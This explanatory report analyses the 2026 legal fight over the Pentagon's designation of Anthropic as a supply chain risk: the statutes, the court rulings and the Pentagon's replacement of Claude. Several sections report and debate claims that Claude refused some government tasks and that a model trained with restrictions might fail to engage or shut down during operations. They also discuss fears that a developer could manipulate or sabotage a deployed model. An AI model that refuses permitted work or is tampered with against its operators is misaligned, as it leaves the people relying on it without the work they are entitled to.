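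Both FAR terms refer to exclusion and removal orders. Hegseth's Section 4713 letter is neither, and without an order a contractor could argue that it has nothing to report yet, though Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's advice is more cautious. Anthropic fears that the letter could lead to a wider ban, since the Pentagon sits on the council.

### The President's order of 27 February

President Trump did not rely on either statute. On 27 February he posted on Truth Social that every federal agency must "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology". He cited no law, made no formal findings and gave Anthropic no chance to respond. He gave agencies "like the Department of War" six months to phase Claude out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic was not helpful during that time.

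A president directs the executive branch, and agencies usually have wide discretion over which software they use, so a simple instruction to buy something else might have attracted little legal attention. The president's order applied only to agencies, and private companies could still use Claude in their own business. Courts rarely issue orders against a president personally, and Anthropic sued the agencies that carried out the president's order.

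Many agencies acted within hours, although the order was only a social media post. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California listed their responses:

- The General Services Administration suspended all Anthropic models on USAi, its AI service for federal agencies.
- The Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude.
- State Department staff received instructions to cancel everything with Anthropic and "strip them out as a sub", meaning as a subcontractor.
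- The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after nuclear weapons, told its teams to pause any work it funded that used Anthropic's model.

The last two responses affected contractors as well as civil servants. The General Services Administration restored Claude on 3 April, after the San Francisco court's preliminary injunction. In August the court ruled against most of the agencies that had cut ties with Anthropic.

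### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 would have done the opposite and compelled Anthropic to sell. Presidents have delegated its main power to department heads, and the Pentagon regularly uses it to move its orders ahead of those of a supplier's other customers. An official has to judge that an order is necessary or appropriate for national defence, which is an easy standard to meet. The supplier receives the order directly and has a short time to accept or reject it. Wilfully disobeying an order is a crime. A company that objects can seek relief from the Commerce Department, which runs the system, and can also go to court.

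Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to remove Anthropic's restrictions. The Act is well established as a way to put Pentagon orders ahead of other customers' orders, but not as a way to rewrite the terms of a software licence. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a supplier may reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's usual terms of sale, or if the order is for something the supplier does not provide. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms, and that it did not sell an unrestricted Claude.

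The government would have had a reasonable answer, because Anthropic already supplied Claude Gov and its two prohibitions existed only in the contract. Removing them would have required no new engineering. An order to retrain the model to stop refusing certain requests would have been much harder to defend. Hegseth never carried out the threat, so no court ruled on these arguments.

### Hegseth's statement and his two letters

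Hegseth posted a statement on X at 5:14 p.m., less than an hour and a half after the President's. He told the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and said the Pentagon would keep using Claude for up to six months. He also said that, effective immediately, no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

Taken literally, this would have severely harmed Anthropic by forcing Google and Amazon Web Services to choose between their military contracts and their business with the company, including hosting Claude for customers with no connection to the government. Both sell cloud services to the Pentagon, and Anthropic disclosed in its *Petition for Review* (2026) that each owned at least 10% of the company.

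The two letters dated 3 March were much narrower. In the Section 3252 letter, Hegseth excluded Anthropic from work on national security systems and gave it 30 days to appeal. In the Section 4713 letter, he applied every procurement action the statute allows to "all" the Anthropic products it covers. That decision stands until he changes it in writing. Neither letter stopped contractors from buying Claude for unrelated work.

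The Pentagon's chief information officer then issued a memorandum, which the San Francisco court dates to 5 March and Anthropic's brief to 6 March. He gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all department systems and networks, and told officials to put the restriction into every current and future contract. The restriction goes well beyond national security systems, so it fits Section 4713 better than Section 3252.

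Government lawyers later conceded that no statute supported the ban on all commercial activity. The law firm Kilpatrick told clients in *Anthropic's Motion for Stay Regarding FASCSA Designation Denied by DC Circuit* (2026) that the statement had no legal effect. But the government's lawyer refused to agree to an injunction against it and said the Pentagon "will take action as needed".

The statement could do much of its damage without being legally enforceable, because contractors had good reason to fear that the Pentagon would not renew their contracts if they ignored the ban. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the government's measures, and the company feared losing billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

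The San Francisco court struck down the statement and the Section 3252 designation in August, but the Section 4713 letter remained in effect. Michael could therefore say on 3 September that Anthropic was still a designated risk for the Pentagon and its contractors (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*, 2026).

### One contractor, three uses of Claude

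Suppose a defence contractor uses Claude to draft invoices and, under an ordinary commercial licence, to write code. It also sells the Army a planning tool that includes Claude. The table shows which of these uses each instrument would stop if it were in force.

| Instrument | Billing office | Programmers' tools | Product sold to the Army |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending Anthropic's own Pentagon agreement | No | No | No |
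| Section 3252 letter | No | No | Yes, if it is part of a national security system |
| Section 4713 letter | Probably not | Probably, on Pentagon work | Yes |
| President's order | No | Not directly | Yes, after the phase-out |
| Hegseth's statement, taken literally | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Government-wide exclusion order | Probably not | Probably, on federal work | Yes |
| Defense Production Act order | No | No | No, since it compels supply |

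The entries for Section 3252 follow what the government told the San Francisco court. According to Wiley, the government's lawyers said that contractors could use Claude for commercial work and for other agencies, and that programmers with a general licence could use it to write software for a national security system. The ban would apply to the planning tool if Anthropic was a formal subcontractor for it. If the contractor sold payroll software to the Army instead, Section 3252 would not apply, because routine administrative systems are not national security systems.

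The government's concessions do not necessarily apply to Section 4713. According to Anthropic's brief, the government told the D.C. Circuit that contractors "may not use [Anthropic's] products while working on Department contracts". That would cover a programmer who uses Claude to write the Army's planning tool, but not a colleague who uses it on a bank's website. In April, Kilpatrick advised that the ban was narrower, covering only Pentagon work on "covered systems". Because the two readings differ, a cautious contractor would keep Claude out of all its Pentagon programming until the department clarifies the ban's scope.

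The billing office is harder to classify. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects the treatment of administrative work to depend on the facts of each case. Drafting ordinary invoices is probably safe because it is not part of what the Army is buying. Invoices that contain controlled unclassified information, such as a weapon's delivery schedule, are riskier because Section 4713 specifically covers processing that information.

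The programmers also have to worry about code that Claude has already written. Trade associations told the San Francisco court that their members faced a "compliance crisis" over products containing work done with Anthropic's help. The Section 3252 concession would not require the contractor to rewrite that code. The argument for leaving it alone is also fairly strong under Section 4713, because Anthropic cannot manipulate finished code that the contractor has reviewed and now maintains itself. The planning tool, however, runs Claude every time someone uses it, so the contractor has to replace the model or lose the sale.

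## What the courts decided, and why they disagreed

Anthropic won in San Francisco but lost in Washington, and the Washington ruling was enough to let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its contracts. Much of the split is explained by the different statutes the two courts applied, but they also drew different conclusions from the same facts. Applying the same clause of the Constitution, they disagreed on whether the government should have let Anthropic respond before acting.

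### Why there were two cases

Anthropic had to challenge the Section 4713 designation directly in the D.C. Circuit, under a review provision that the law firm Jones Walker identifies as 41 U.S.C. § 1327. It challenged the Section 3252 designation, President Trump's order and Hegseth's statement on X in the federal trial court in San Francisco, its home city, where Judge Rita Lin heard the case.

The courts therefore had different questions to decide. Lin had to consider three measures, more than a dozen agencies and several constitutional claims together. The D.C. Circuit had to decide only whether Hegseth had lawfully excluded Anthropic under Section 4713. Neither court reviews the other, and appeals from Lin's rulings go to the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states.

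### The rulings of March and April

On 26 March Lin granted a preliminary injunction against what she called "broad punitive measures", according to *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks*, an analysis by the Washington think tank AEI. Her order restored the position of 27 February, before the President's post. It did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from lawfully moving to other suppliers. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit on 2 April but did not ask for an emergency suspension of the order.

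Anthropic had asked the D.C. Circuit for similar protection on 11 March. On 8 April Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused to suspend the Section 4713 designation while they heard the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing the Pentagon's supply of AI "during an active military conflict".

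The judges did agree to hear the case quickly, with oral argument on 19 May. Their April order mostly concerned the harm that waiting would do to each side. The docket records no dissent from that order, although Henderson later sided with Anthropic.

### The final rulings

Lin gave judgment on 27 August without a trial because the parties agreed on the important facts. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it due process and violated Section 3252. Lin called the government's record "slim" because its only explanation was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael. Michael wrote it one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the designation, and Lin inferred that he was justifying a decision Hegseth had already made.

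She also noticed that Michael's reasons kept changing. On 17 March he told the court it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later, after Anthropic had explained that it could not access an installed model, he discussed only the risk from future updates.

Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the President had no power to issue his order, because the company had barely argued the point. She struck down the Section 3252 designation and Hegseth's statement, and blocked the agencies from carrying out the President's order.

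The D.C. Circuit ruled on 25 September. Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Rao joined, and Henderson dissented. Trump appointed Katsas and Rao, and President George H. W. Bush appointed Henderson. The opinions, listed by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, name fifteen outside briefs supporting Anthropic and one supporting the Pentagon. Anthropic's supporters included 149 former judges, former Defense Secretary Leon Panetta, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google.

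The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude presented a national security risk, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The court rejected Anthropic's statutory and constitutional claims.

In her dissent, Henderson thought that Congress had meant to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to cover an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. MeriTalk quotes her as writing, "I cannot agree that this is the scenario the Congress had in mind". The Clearinghouse describes her as arguing that Anthropic *did* fit the statute's definition of a supply chain risk, but her own words rule this out.

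### Whether a risk finding requires malice

Lin held that Section 3252 covers covert attacks by an adversary, not a supplier's open position on contract terms. She relied on the statute's words, a 2010 Senate report about counterfeit and malicious code, and the Pentagon's own 2012 instructions, which described the danger as sabotage by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". She saw no reason to expect sabotage from Anthropic after months of polite negotiation.

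In Washington, Katsas held that Section 4713 doesn't require a bad motive. RedState reports that he accepted Anthropic's "noble intentions" in restricting Claude. But he reasoned that Anthropic already "manipulates" the product by deliberately training it to refuse certain uses, which makes the risk of manipulation a "certainty". According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority considered what a supplier does to a product's function, not the supplier's motive.

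The majority said the two rulings are compatible because "adversary" in Section 3252 implies hostility and "any person" in Section 4713 does not. That is partly right, since Lin would have lost her plainest textual argument under Section 4713. But both definitions begin with "sabotage" and malicious tampering, so a judge who read Section 4713 as Lin read Section 3252 could still have concluded that "manipulate" means something similarly malicious. Henderson, who was reading the same statute as Katsas, took roughly that view.

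The most serious criticism of the Washington ruling is that it covers too many suppliers. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its decision, although Congress had described the threats it had in mind. Henderson described the choice a contractor will face: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

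The majority's definition of manipulation is wide enough that it surely covers OpenAI's safety filters on the Pentagon's system. If training a model to refuse is manipulation, so is filtering a model already in use. Hegseth could therefore designate OpenAI under the same definition.

The majority's reply is that the definition is only the first step, because the secretary must still make the findings on necessity and milder measures, and that a commander whose system stops working is in the same danger whatever the developer's motive.

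This would be a good answer if judges examined the secretary's other findings closely, but the majority accepted them, including the finding that only immediate exclusion would be enough. Lin found only boilerplate in support of the parallel finding under Section 3252. Hegseth had sent six identical letters to congressional committees, and none included the required discussion of milder measures. If courts accept such findings without asking what else the Pentagon considered, Henderson is probably right that a supplier who refuses it has little protection.

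### Whether training the model is enough

By the time of the final rulings, the government no longer argued that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation. At the May hearing, Katsas told the lawyers to forget about the "kill switch" and consider what remained. "The model is unpredictable," he said, according to Axios.

For the majority, it was still enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains. Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a critical defence system might "fail to engage". Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes him on the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly".

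He relied on evidence that Claude had refused some tasks for government users and that the Pentagon had been left unsure whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an overseas operation. Media reports in the record identify that operation as the capture of Nicolás Maduro.

Lin had considered what appear to be the same two episodes and found little cause for concern in either. The refusals on her record were at the CDC, and Anthropic had helped to fix them. The record didn't show whether the Anthropic executive who had questioned Claude's use in the operation was worried about Claude's competence, the law or something else, and nobody at Anthropic had tried to stop the operation. The Pentagon had also audited its existing Anthropic software for tampering and did not claim to have found any.

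Some of this disagreement comes from the statutes. Lin was considering whether Anthropic might secretly sabotage a system, and an open refusal is hardly evidence of that. Katsas was considering whether Anthropic's choices might stop a system from doing what the Pentagon wants, and an open refusal is relevant to that question.

The rest of the disagreement is about facts, and Lin's account is closer to the evidence. The CDC was not using Claude Gov, and in published accounts of the case, neither judge pointed to an occasion when Claude Gov had refused an order. Katsas makes a stronger general point that a developer can build a limit into a model and testing might miss it, but this is equally true of competitors' models.

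Supporters of the Pentagon think Lin underrated the uncertainty military planners face. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) wrote for the America First Policy Institute that Lin gave too little weight to what happens when a "mission-critical AI vendor" keeps control over lawful military uses. Thayer also filed the only outside brief supporting the Pentagon in Washington. The argument is strong for weapons, because a planner who can't be sure a model will respond has to plan as if it won't.

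Lin answered that the Pentagon may choose any supplier it likes, and that uncertainty about Claude is a good reason not to buy it. Her order doesn't prevent that choice. The government replied that even if it stopped buying Claude, Anthropic could still be a subcontractor. Lin noted that Michael's memorandum never mentioned this problem, and that limits on subcontracts with debarred companies already exist.

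That part of her answer is weaker than the rest, because an agency would first need a cause to debar Anthropic, and the exemption for off-the-shelf products may well cover Claude. The Pentagon probably needed some tool to reach its contractors' software. It could have written a requirement into the contracts where Claude's reliability mattered, which would have taken longer but affected fewer companies.

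### Speech or a failed negotiation

The First Amendment bars the government from punishing a company for its speech. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have responded the same way without the speech.

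Lin found evidence of motive in the government's own words. Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his statement. Michael wrote in his memorandum that the company's risk level had risen partly because it was using the talks for public relations and behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Nobody in the record had called Anthropic a supply chain risk until the dispute reached the newspapers. Hegseth and Trump announced the penalties the day after Amodei's public refusal, before anyone had begun the formal process.

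The government argued that remarks about a contract negotiation aren't protected speech. Lin disagreed, because limits on the government's use of frontier AI are a matter of public concern. She pressed the point at the 30 July hearing, which Parloff (2026) covered live in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*. The government's lawyer would not say whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the President would be unconstitutional.

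Courts give the government more freedom when it acts as an employer or a customer than when it regulates the public. Lin thought the measures went far beyond a customer's decisions because Hegseth had told private companies to stop dealing with each other. She added that Anthropic would win even under the more lenient test.

The D.C. Circuit's majority concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for the company's advocacy. Anthropic had cited Hegseth's attack on its rhetoric, but this did not persuade the majority.

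This disagreement comes partly from what each court was reviewing. Government lawyers agreed in San Francisco that Lin should consider the measures together, so the President's post and Hegseth's statement influenced her view of the formal designation. The majority had to rule only on the Section 4713 decision. The statutes don't explain the disagreement, because the First Amendment applies equally to both.

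The timing favours the majority more than Lin allowed. Hegseth threatened the designation on 24 February, two days before Amodei's public refusal, and he gave Anthropic a way to avoid it by accepting "all lawful uses". He is unlikely to have carried out the threat if the company had agreed. Lin thought he might have, because the government later told her it feared secret changes to the model whatever the contract allowed. But its lawyers made that argument months afterwards, so it is weak evidence of what Hegseth would have done in February.

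Lin better explains the scale of the response. A company that refuses a contract term normally loses the contract. The government instead tried to cut Anthropic off from every agency and from thousands of private businesses, and publicly denounced its views. The refusal probably triggered the designation, and the public argument probably explains why the government went so much further. If so, Lin was right about the President's order and Hegseth's statement, and the majority's view of the Section 4713 letter is defensible. Even on the letter, Michael's memorandum is a problem for the Pentagon, because he listed Anthropic's dealings with the press among his reasons.

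### Whether Anthropic should have had a say first

The Fifth Amendment's due process clause generally requires the government to give notice and a chance to respond before it takes away a right. Anthropic had no right to a contract, but Lin held that it had a right to compete for government work on the same terms as other companies, and that the government had taken that right away while damaging the company's reputation.

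Her main precedent was a D.C. Circuit decision from 18 August, nine days before her ruling. It concerned Hesai Technology, which the Pentagon had put on a public list of "Chinese military companies". The court held that the label harmed Hesai's reputation and made it ineligible for some contracts. Unless the Pentagon had a particular reason for urgency, it had to disclose its unclassified evidence and let the company respond before listing it.

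Lin saw no urgency in Anthropic's case. Michael's main fear, remote interference, was a misunderstanding that Anthropic could have corrected if anyone had asked. The fear about future models was not urgent either, because the Pentagon decides when to install them.

The D.C. Circuit's majority found that the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it, and had let the company contest it afterwards. In an emergency, Section 4713 allows an agency to exclude a company first, then notify it and hear its objections. But a statute can't reduce what the Constitution requires, so the real disagreement was over whether there was an emergency.

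"Promptly" also overstates the government's speed. According to the brief Anthropic filed in Washington, the company received Hegseth's letter on 4 March but did not get the determination itself until 19 March, ten days after it had sued.

The Hesai decision makes this one of the majority's more vulnerable holdings, because full appeals courts often rehear cases to keep their precedents consistent. The Pentagon can argue that Hesai was not supplying a model to military networks at the start of a war.

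But winning on this point might not help Anthropic much. In Hesai's case, the D.C. Circuit told the Pentagon to redo its procedure but left the label in place in the meantime, as it had done with groups on the government's terrorist list. The Pentagon already heard Anthropic's objections and reaffirmed the designation in June.

### What the government's continued use of Claude proves

The government kept dealing with Anthropic after calling it a danger. Hegseth allowed up to six months for the transition, Michael kept negotiating, and the White House discussed projects involving Mythos. Lin thought none of this was consistent with a real fear of sabotage.

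The government's lawyers argued that the negotiations showed the dispute was not about speech, because if it had been, the Pentagon would have stopped talking to Anthropic after the company went public. Lin replied that officials seemed to be doing two things at once, and that punishing Anthropic publicly and then quietly making a deal with it would still be retaliation.

Anthropic's similar argument in Washington, that the six-month transition disproved any emergency, did not persuade the majority.

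The Pentagon's continued use of the model is strong evidence that nobody feared sabotage, since a sensible commander would not leave a suspected saboteur's software running for six months. It is much weaker evidence that the Pentagon thought the model reliable. It might keep a model that could refuse some tasks while it looked for another, because removing the model overnight during a war would cause the disruption the Pentagon was trying to avoid. The courts could therefore reach different conclusions partly because Section 3252 is about sabotage, while the majority read Section 4713 to include unreliability.

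But the six months weaken the Pentagon's claim of urgency under either statute. If Claude could safely stay for 180 days, waiting 30 of them for the reply that Section 4713 normally allows would have done little harm.

### Distrust as a ground for exclusion

After the government dropped its claim about remote interference and conceded that other models were just as opaque, Lin found that "trust" was the only ground that set Anthropic apart. Sharon Swingle, the government's lawyer in Washington, also suggested that trust was the main issue, citing a "very real prospect of new red lines" and an "increasingly hostile posture" in the negotiations.

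There is a serious argument for letting the Pentagon act on distrust of a developer. A buyer can't fully inspect a model, so it relies on the developer's good faith, and evidence about the developer's intentions matters more than it would for a truck. At the May hearing, Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Henderson, however, called Hegseth's decision a "spectacular overreach".

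Lin objected that if the secretary may designate any supplier he finds "too arrogant or difficult to 'trust'", the statute's requirement that exclusion be *necessary* no longer restrains him. She was writing about Section 3252, but Section 4713 has the same requirement.

Anthropic's behaviour was also poor evidence that it would tamper with a model. A developer planning to do that would do better to sign the clause and say nothing, whereas Anthropic publicly told the Pentagon which uses it objected to. Swingle's worry about new red lines is more reasonable, since a company that has insisted on two limits might later insist on a third. But that worry is about a future contract, which the Pentagon could decline to sign.

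If criticism counts as evidence of untrustworthiness, suppliers have a reason to keep quiet. In a brief to Lin, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's measures would discourage open debate among the people who best understand how the technology could go wrong. A better rule, which neither court adopted, would let the Pentagon act on distrust based on a supplier's conduct, such as hiding a refusal or misreporting a test, but not its opinions.

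### The pending appeals and the bans now in force

Anthropic's request for a rehearing is still before the full D.C. Circuit, where a majority of the active judges would have to vote for it. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the panel delayed the effect of its September decision. The delay makes little practical difference because the judges had never suspended the designation. For the same reason, a vote to rehear the case would normally set aside the panel's judgment but leave the designation in force, unless the full court also suspended it.

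The government's appeal of Lin's March injunction was on hold in the Ninth Circuit when she issued her final judgment, because both sides had agreed to wait for the D.C. Circuit to rule. Her judgment made that appeal largely moot, since a permanent injunction replaces a preliminary one. To overturn the permanent injunction, the government would have to appeal the judgment itself, normally within 60 days. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* reported in October that there had been no further action in the California case.

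| Measure | Status on 6 December 2026 | Practical effect |
|---|---|---|
| President's order to all agencies | Blocked by Lin's ruling | Civilian agencies may buy Claude, or lawfully choose not to |
| Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity | Struck down by Lin | Military contractors may deal with Anthropic outside their Pentagon work |
| Section 3252 designation | Struck down by Lin | None |
| Section 4713 designation | In force | The Pentagon may exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it |

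Because of the annual review, Hegseth or his successor will have to decide in 2027 whether to keep the Section 4713 designation, even if the full court refuses to hear the case.

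## What it takes to replace one supplier's model

The Pentagon took a little over seven months to stop using Claude, from Hegseth's order of 27 February to 5 October, when it said it had finished. Installing a different model on a classified network takes minutes, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, and a source close to Palantir told the magazine that the swap is "simple". The delay came mostly from what staff and contractors had built around the model.

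### Where the time goes

The Pentagon has to find out where a model is used before it can remove it. Claude reached military users through Palantir, cloud providers and other contractors' products, so the Pentagon couldn't rely on its own contract with Anthropic to identify where Claude was used. Even in February, officials were asking the military commands how much they used it, according to Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* (2026).

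Purchase records also don't show when people use their own accounts at work. IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* describes a Wired investigation into a contractor who allegedly connected a personal account for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to an unclassified Pentagon system for about two months. Accenture says an independent investigation found the allegations to be without merit.

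Security officials then have to approve the replacement, including its connections to other software. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon "takes months and months and months". Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, estimated in a Reuters report carried by Air Force Times (2026) that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

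Earlier technical choices affect how much work it takes to replace a model. A defence official told Defense One that Claude got onto classified networks first partly because it was the easiest model to run on Amazon's cloud, which supplies the largest share of the Pentagon's main cloud contract. Google, by contrast, ran Gemini on its own cloud.

Programmers also have to rewrite the prompts that tell the model what to do. Suppose an intelligence tool asks Claude to read patrol reports and return each vehicle's type, location and time, separated by commas. Another program turns the answer into symbols on a map. A new model given the same prompt might add a polite opening sentence or write the time differently, and the map program would fail or, worse, put a symbol in the wrong place. Each fix is small, but a large platform has many prompts. Reuters reported that developers had used Claude Code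 to build multiple prompts and workflows in Maven, and that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software.

The tool then needs testing on the real task. According to Defense One's sources, operators would have to check that a replacement worked as the military expected, reconfigure the data they fed it, and re-examine how they shared data in real time with the intelligence agencies, which also used Claude widely. Testing is much easier if someone has recorded how well the old model did the task, because without that record testers can find obvious failures but can't tell whether the new model is slightly worse.

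Users also have to learn to work with the new model, and the staff who built the most elaborate workflows lose the most. People who have worked with a model for months know which answers to double-check. Kahn, who studies automation bias (the tendency to delegate too much to machines), worries that they will keep looking for Claude's mistakes while the new model makes different ones.

The Pentagon can do much of this work before it needs to change suppliers:

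| Part of the work | What the Pentagon can do in advance | What has to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the model | Make suppliers declare which models their products contain | Looking for personal accounts and undeclared uses |
| Approving a replacement | Clear a second model and its main connections | Reviewing newer versions |
| Rewriting prompts and software | Keep prompts separate from the rest of the program, with a second set for another model | Fixing whatever breaks in daily use |
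| Testing on real tasks | Write the tests and record the current model's scores | Testing the version that will actually replace it |
| Retraining users | Give staff regular practice with two models | Learning how the new model fails under pressure |

Approval is probably the most valuable of these to finish early, because programmers can't properly test a tool on a network where the new model isn't yet allowed to run. Despite their 2025 agreements, OpenAI, Google and xAI still had models only on unclassified systems in mid-February 2026, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). A senior official conceded to Axios that replacing Claude would be massively disruptive. Fortune reported that Michael later said his warning to Hegseth about the Pentagon's dependence on one supplier had been a "whoa moment" for its leadership.

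### From the six-month deadline to October

The Pentagon moved its deadline twice and published only rough figures on its progress.

| Date in 2026 | Order or statement |
|---|---|
| 27 February | Hegseth allows up to six months, which would end on 27 August |
| 6 March | A memorandum allows 180 days, until 2 September |
| 2 April | A second memorandum allows 180 days from its own date, until 29 September |
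| 15 June | The Pentagon says at least two-thirds of its AI workflows have moved off Claude |
| 10 September | Michael says about 90% of classified work has moved and the rest will follow by the end of the month |
| 5 October | The Pentagon says it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products" |
| 20 November | Michael says the Pentagon is not using Claude for war, for its supply chain or for the tasks Anthropic refuses |

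Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, signed both memoranda. In the first, she told commanders to prioritise systems for critical missions such as nuclear weapons and missile defence. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* also lists cyber warfare among the systems affected. Starting with critical systems makes sense if the main danger is a supplier tampering with the model, but it puts the riskiest changes first if the main danger is a hurried replacement.

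Only Davies could grant exemptions. A unit could request one only for a "mission-critical" activity that directly supported national security operations and had no viable alternative, and it had to submit a plan for limiting the risk. Newsmax's *Pentagon Opens Door to Anthropic Use Beyond 6-Month Phaseout* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, quotes the procurement lawyer Franklin Turner predicting "a flurry of waiver requests". The Pentagon has not published how many requests Davies received or approved.

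The military kept using Claude in the Iran war, which began the day after Hegseth's order. A source familiar with the work told CBS News that Claude mainly sifted intelligence reports, found patterns in them and summarised the results. Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, came close to confirming publicly that the military was using Claude in the war. On 17 March, Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported him as saying that it would take more than a month even to start moving off the Anthropic products used in the Iran operations. The reference to Iran may be the reporter's, but it appeared in an account of an interview with Stanley.

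Reuters also found some staff "slow-rolling" the change because they were still building workflows with Claude, while the chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay complying in the hope of a settlement. On 26 March, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that some government leaders privately wanted to keep Claude for both warfighting and cyber defence.

The General Services Administration restored Claude for civilian agencies after Lin's injunction, but the Pentagon did not have to keep using it. Davies reissued her order a week after the injunction. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) found the two memoranda almost identical, except that the April version no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk". She probably dropped the phrase because of the injunction, though the Pentagon did not answer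 questions about it. The new order also extended the deadline by 27 days.

Lower levels of the department used up much of that time. The Air Force did not issue its own order, less than a page long, until 21 May. Its research laboratory wrote to contractors on 9 July, telling them to report every use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and remove the products by 1 September.

In early June the Pentagon was still testing OpenAI, Google and xAI models as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). A week later it announced that two-thirds of its AI workflows had moved and promised never again to be "single-threaded to one AI provider" (Fortune, 2026). If the June and September figures measure roughly the same thing, the first two-thirds took about 15 weeks and the next quarter or so took another 12, which would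 fit the usual pattern of leaving the hardest systems until last. But the figures may not be comparable, because the Pentagon has not said what counts as a workflow and Michael's September figure of 90% covered only classified work.

### What the Pentagon said about remaining use

Michael told reporters on 10 September that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago", according to Vincent. But several people familiar with the matter told the BBC that the department was still using Claude in the last week of September for research, intelligence gathering and operations against Iran, and multiple sources said that Claude was part of Maven. MyJoyOnline republished the BBC report as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*.

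Both accounts may be partly right. Palantir could have changed Maven's default model while some commands kept older workflows running. The BBC's sources included former officials and contractors, who may not have known the current situation, while Michael had a strong incentive to present the change as complete. His claim about Maven is less convincing than the sources' account, because the Pentagon did not announce that it had stopped using Claude until the BBC asked about these accounts. The April memorandum explains most of the delay beyond late August, which the BBC found unexplained.

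Michael's November answer was narrower than the October statement, and he may have had Mythos in mind. In May he had told CNBC that the government was handling Mythos separately, as a "national security moment", because it was good at finding and fixing software flaws, according to Freedom Bunker. One of the BBC's sources said that Pentagon employees had used Mythos throughout the dispute. The NSA had its own access for a time.

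### Whether the replacements are as good

Neither the Pentagon nor Palantir has published measurements of speed or accuracy before and after the change. The public evidence consists of impressions, mostly from people with a stake in the matter.

The early reports were unfavorable. In March an official told Reuters that staff were using Microsoft Excel to do some of Claude's work by hand, such as searching large data sets. Developers complained about losing Claude Code and the agents they had built to go through data. An IT contractor said that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question.

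By September, Michael was saying that the change had "been great" and that users preferred ChatGPT. The new models had improved in the six months between the two sets of accounts. The installed copies of Claude may not have improved as much, so Michael may have been comparing a recent ChatGPT with an older Claude. That comparison would matter to a soldier choosing between them, but it would be weak evidence of which supplier makes the better model.

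Michael praised Grok's speed, but that doesn't address the complaint about its consistency. A commander needs to know how often each model misidentifies a unit or leaves out a warning, and the Pentagon could report those rates without revealing anything about particular operations.

The forecasts were more accurate than the published results. Before the ban, Defense One's sources expected replacement to take from three months to more than a year, and the actual time fell within that range. Saunders's estimate of 12 to 18 months for certification proved too long for most of the work. Political pressure, the war and Hegseth's willingness to waive internal requirements probably all sped up approval. It is unclear how much testing the Pentagon skipped to save time.

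### Contractors

Contractors had to do the same work with less control over the timetable. On 25 February, two days before Anthropic's deadline to answer, Reuters reported that the Pentagon was asking firms including Lockheed Martin to assess their reliance on Anthropic. Lockheed Martin confirmed the contact, and Boeing's defence division said it had no active contracts with Anthropic, according to The Indian Express' *Pentagon asks defense contractors about reliance on Anthropic’s AI services*. Neither company has published its removal costs. Boeing's answer also does not cover any use of Claude in software it buys from others.

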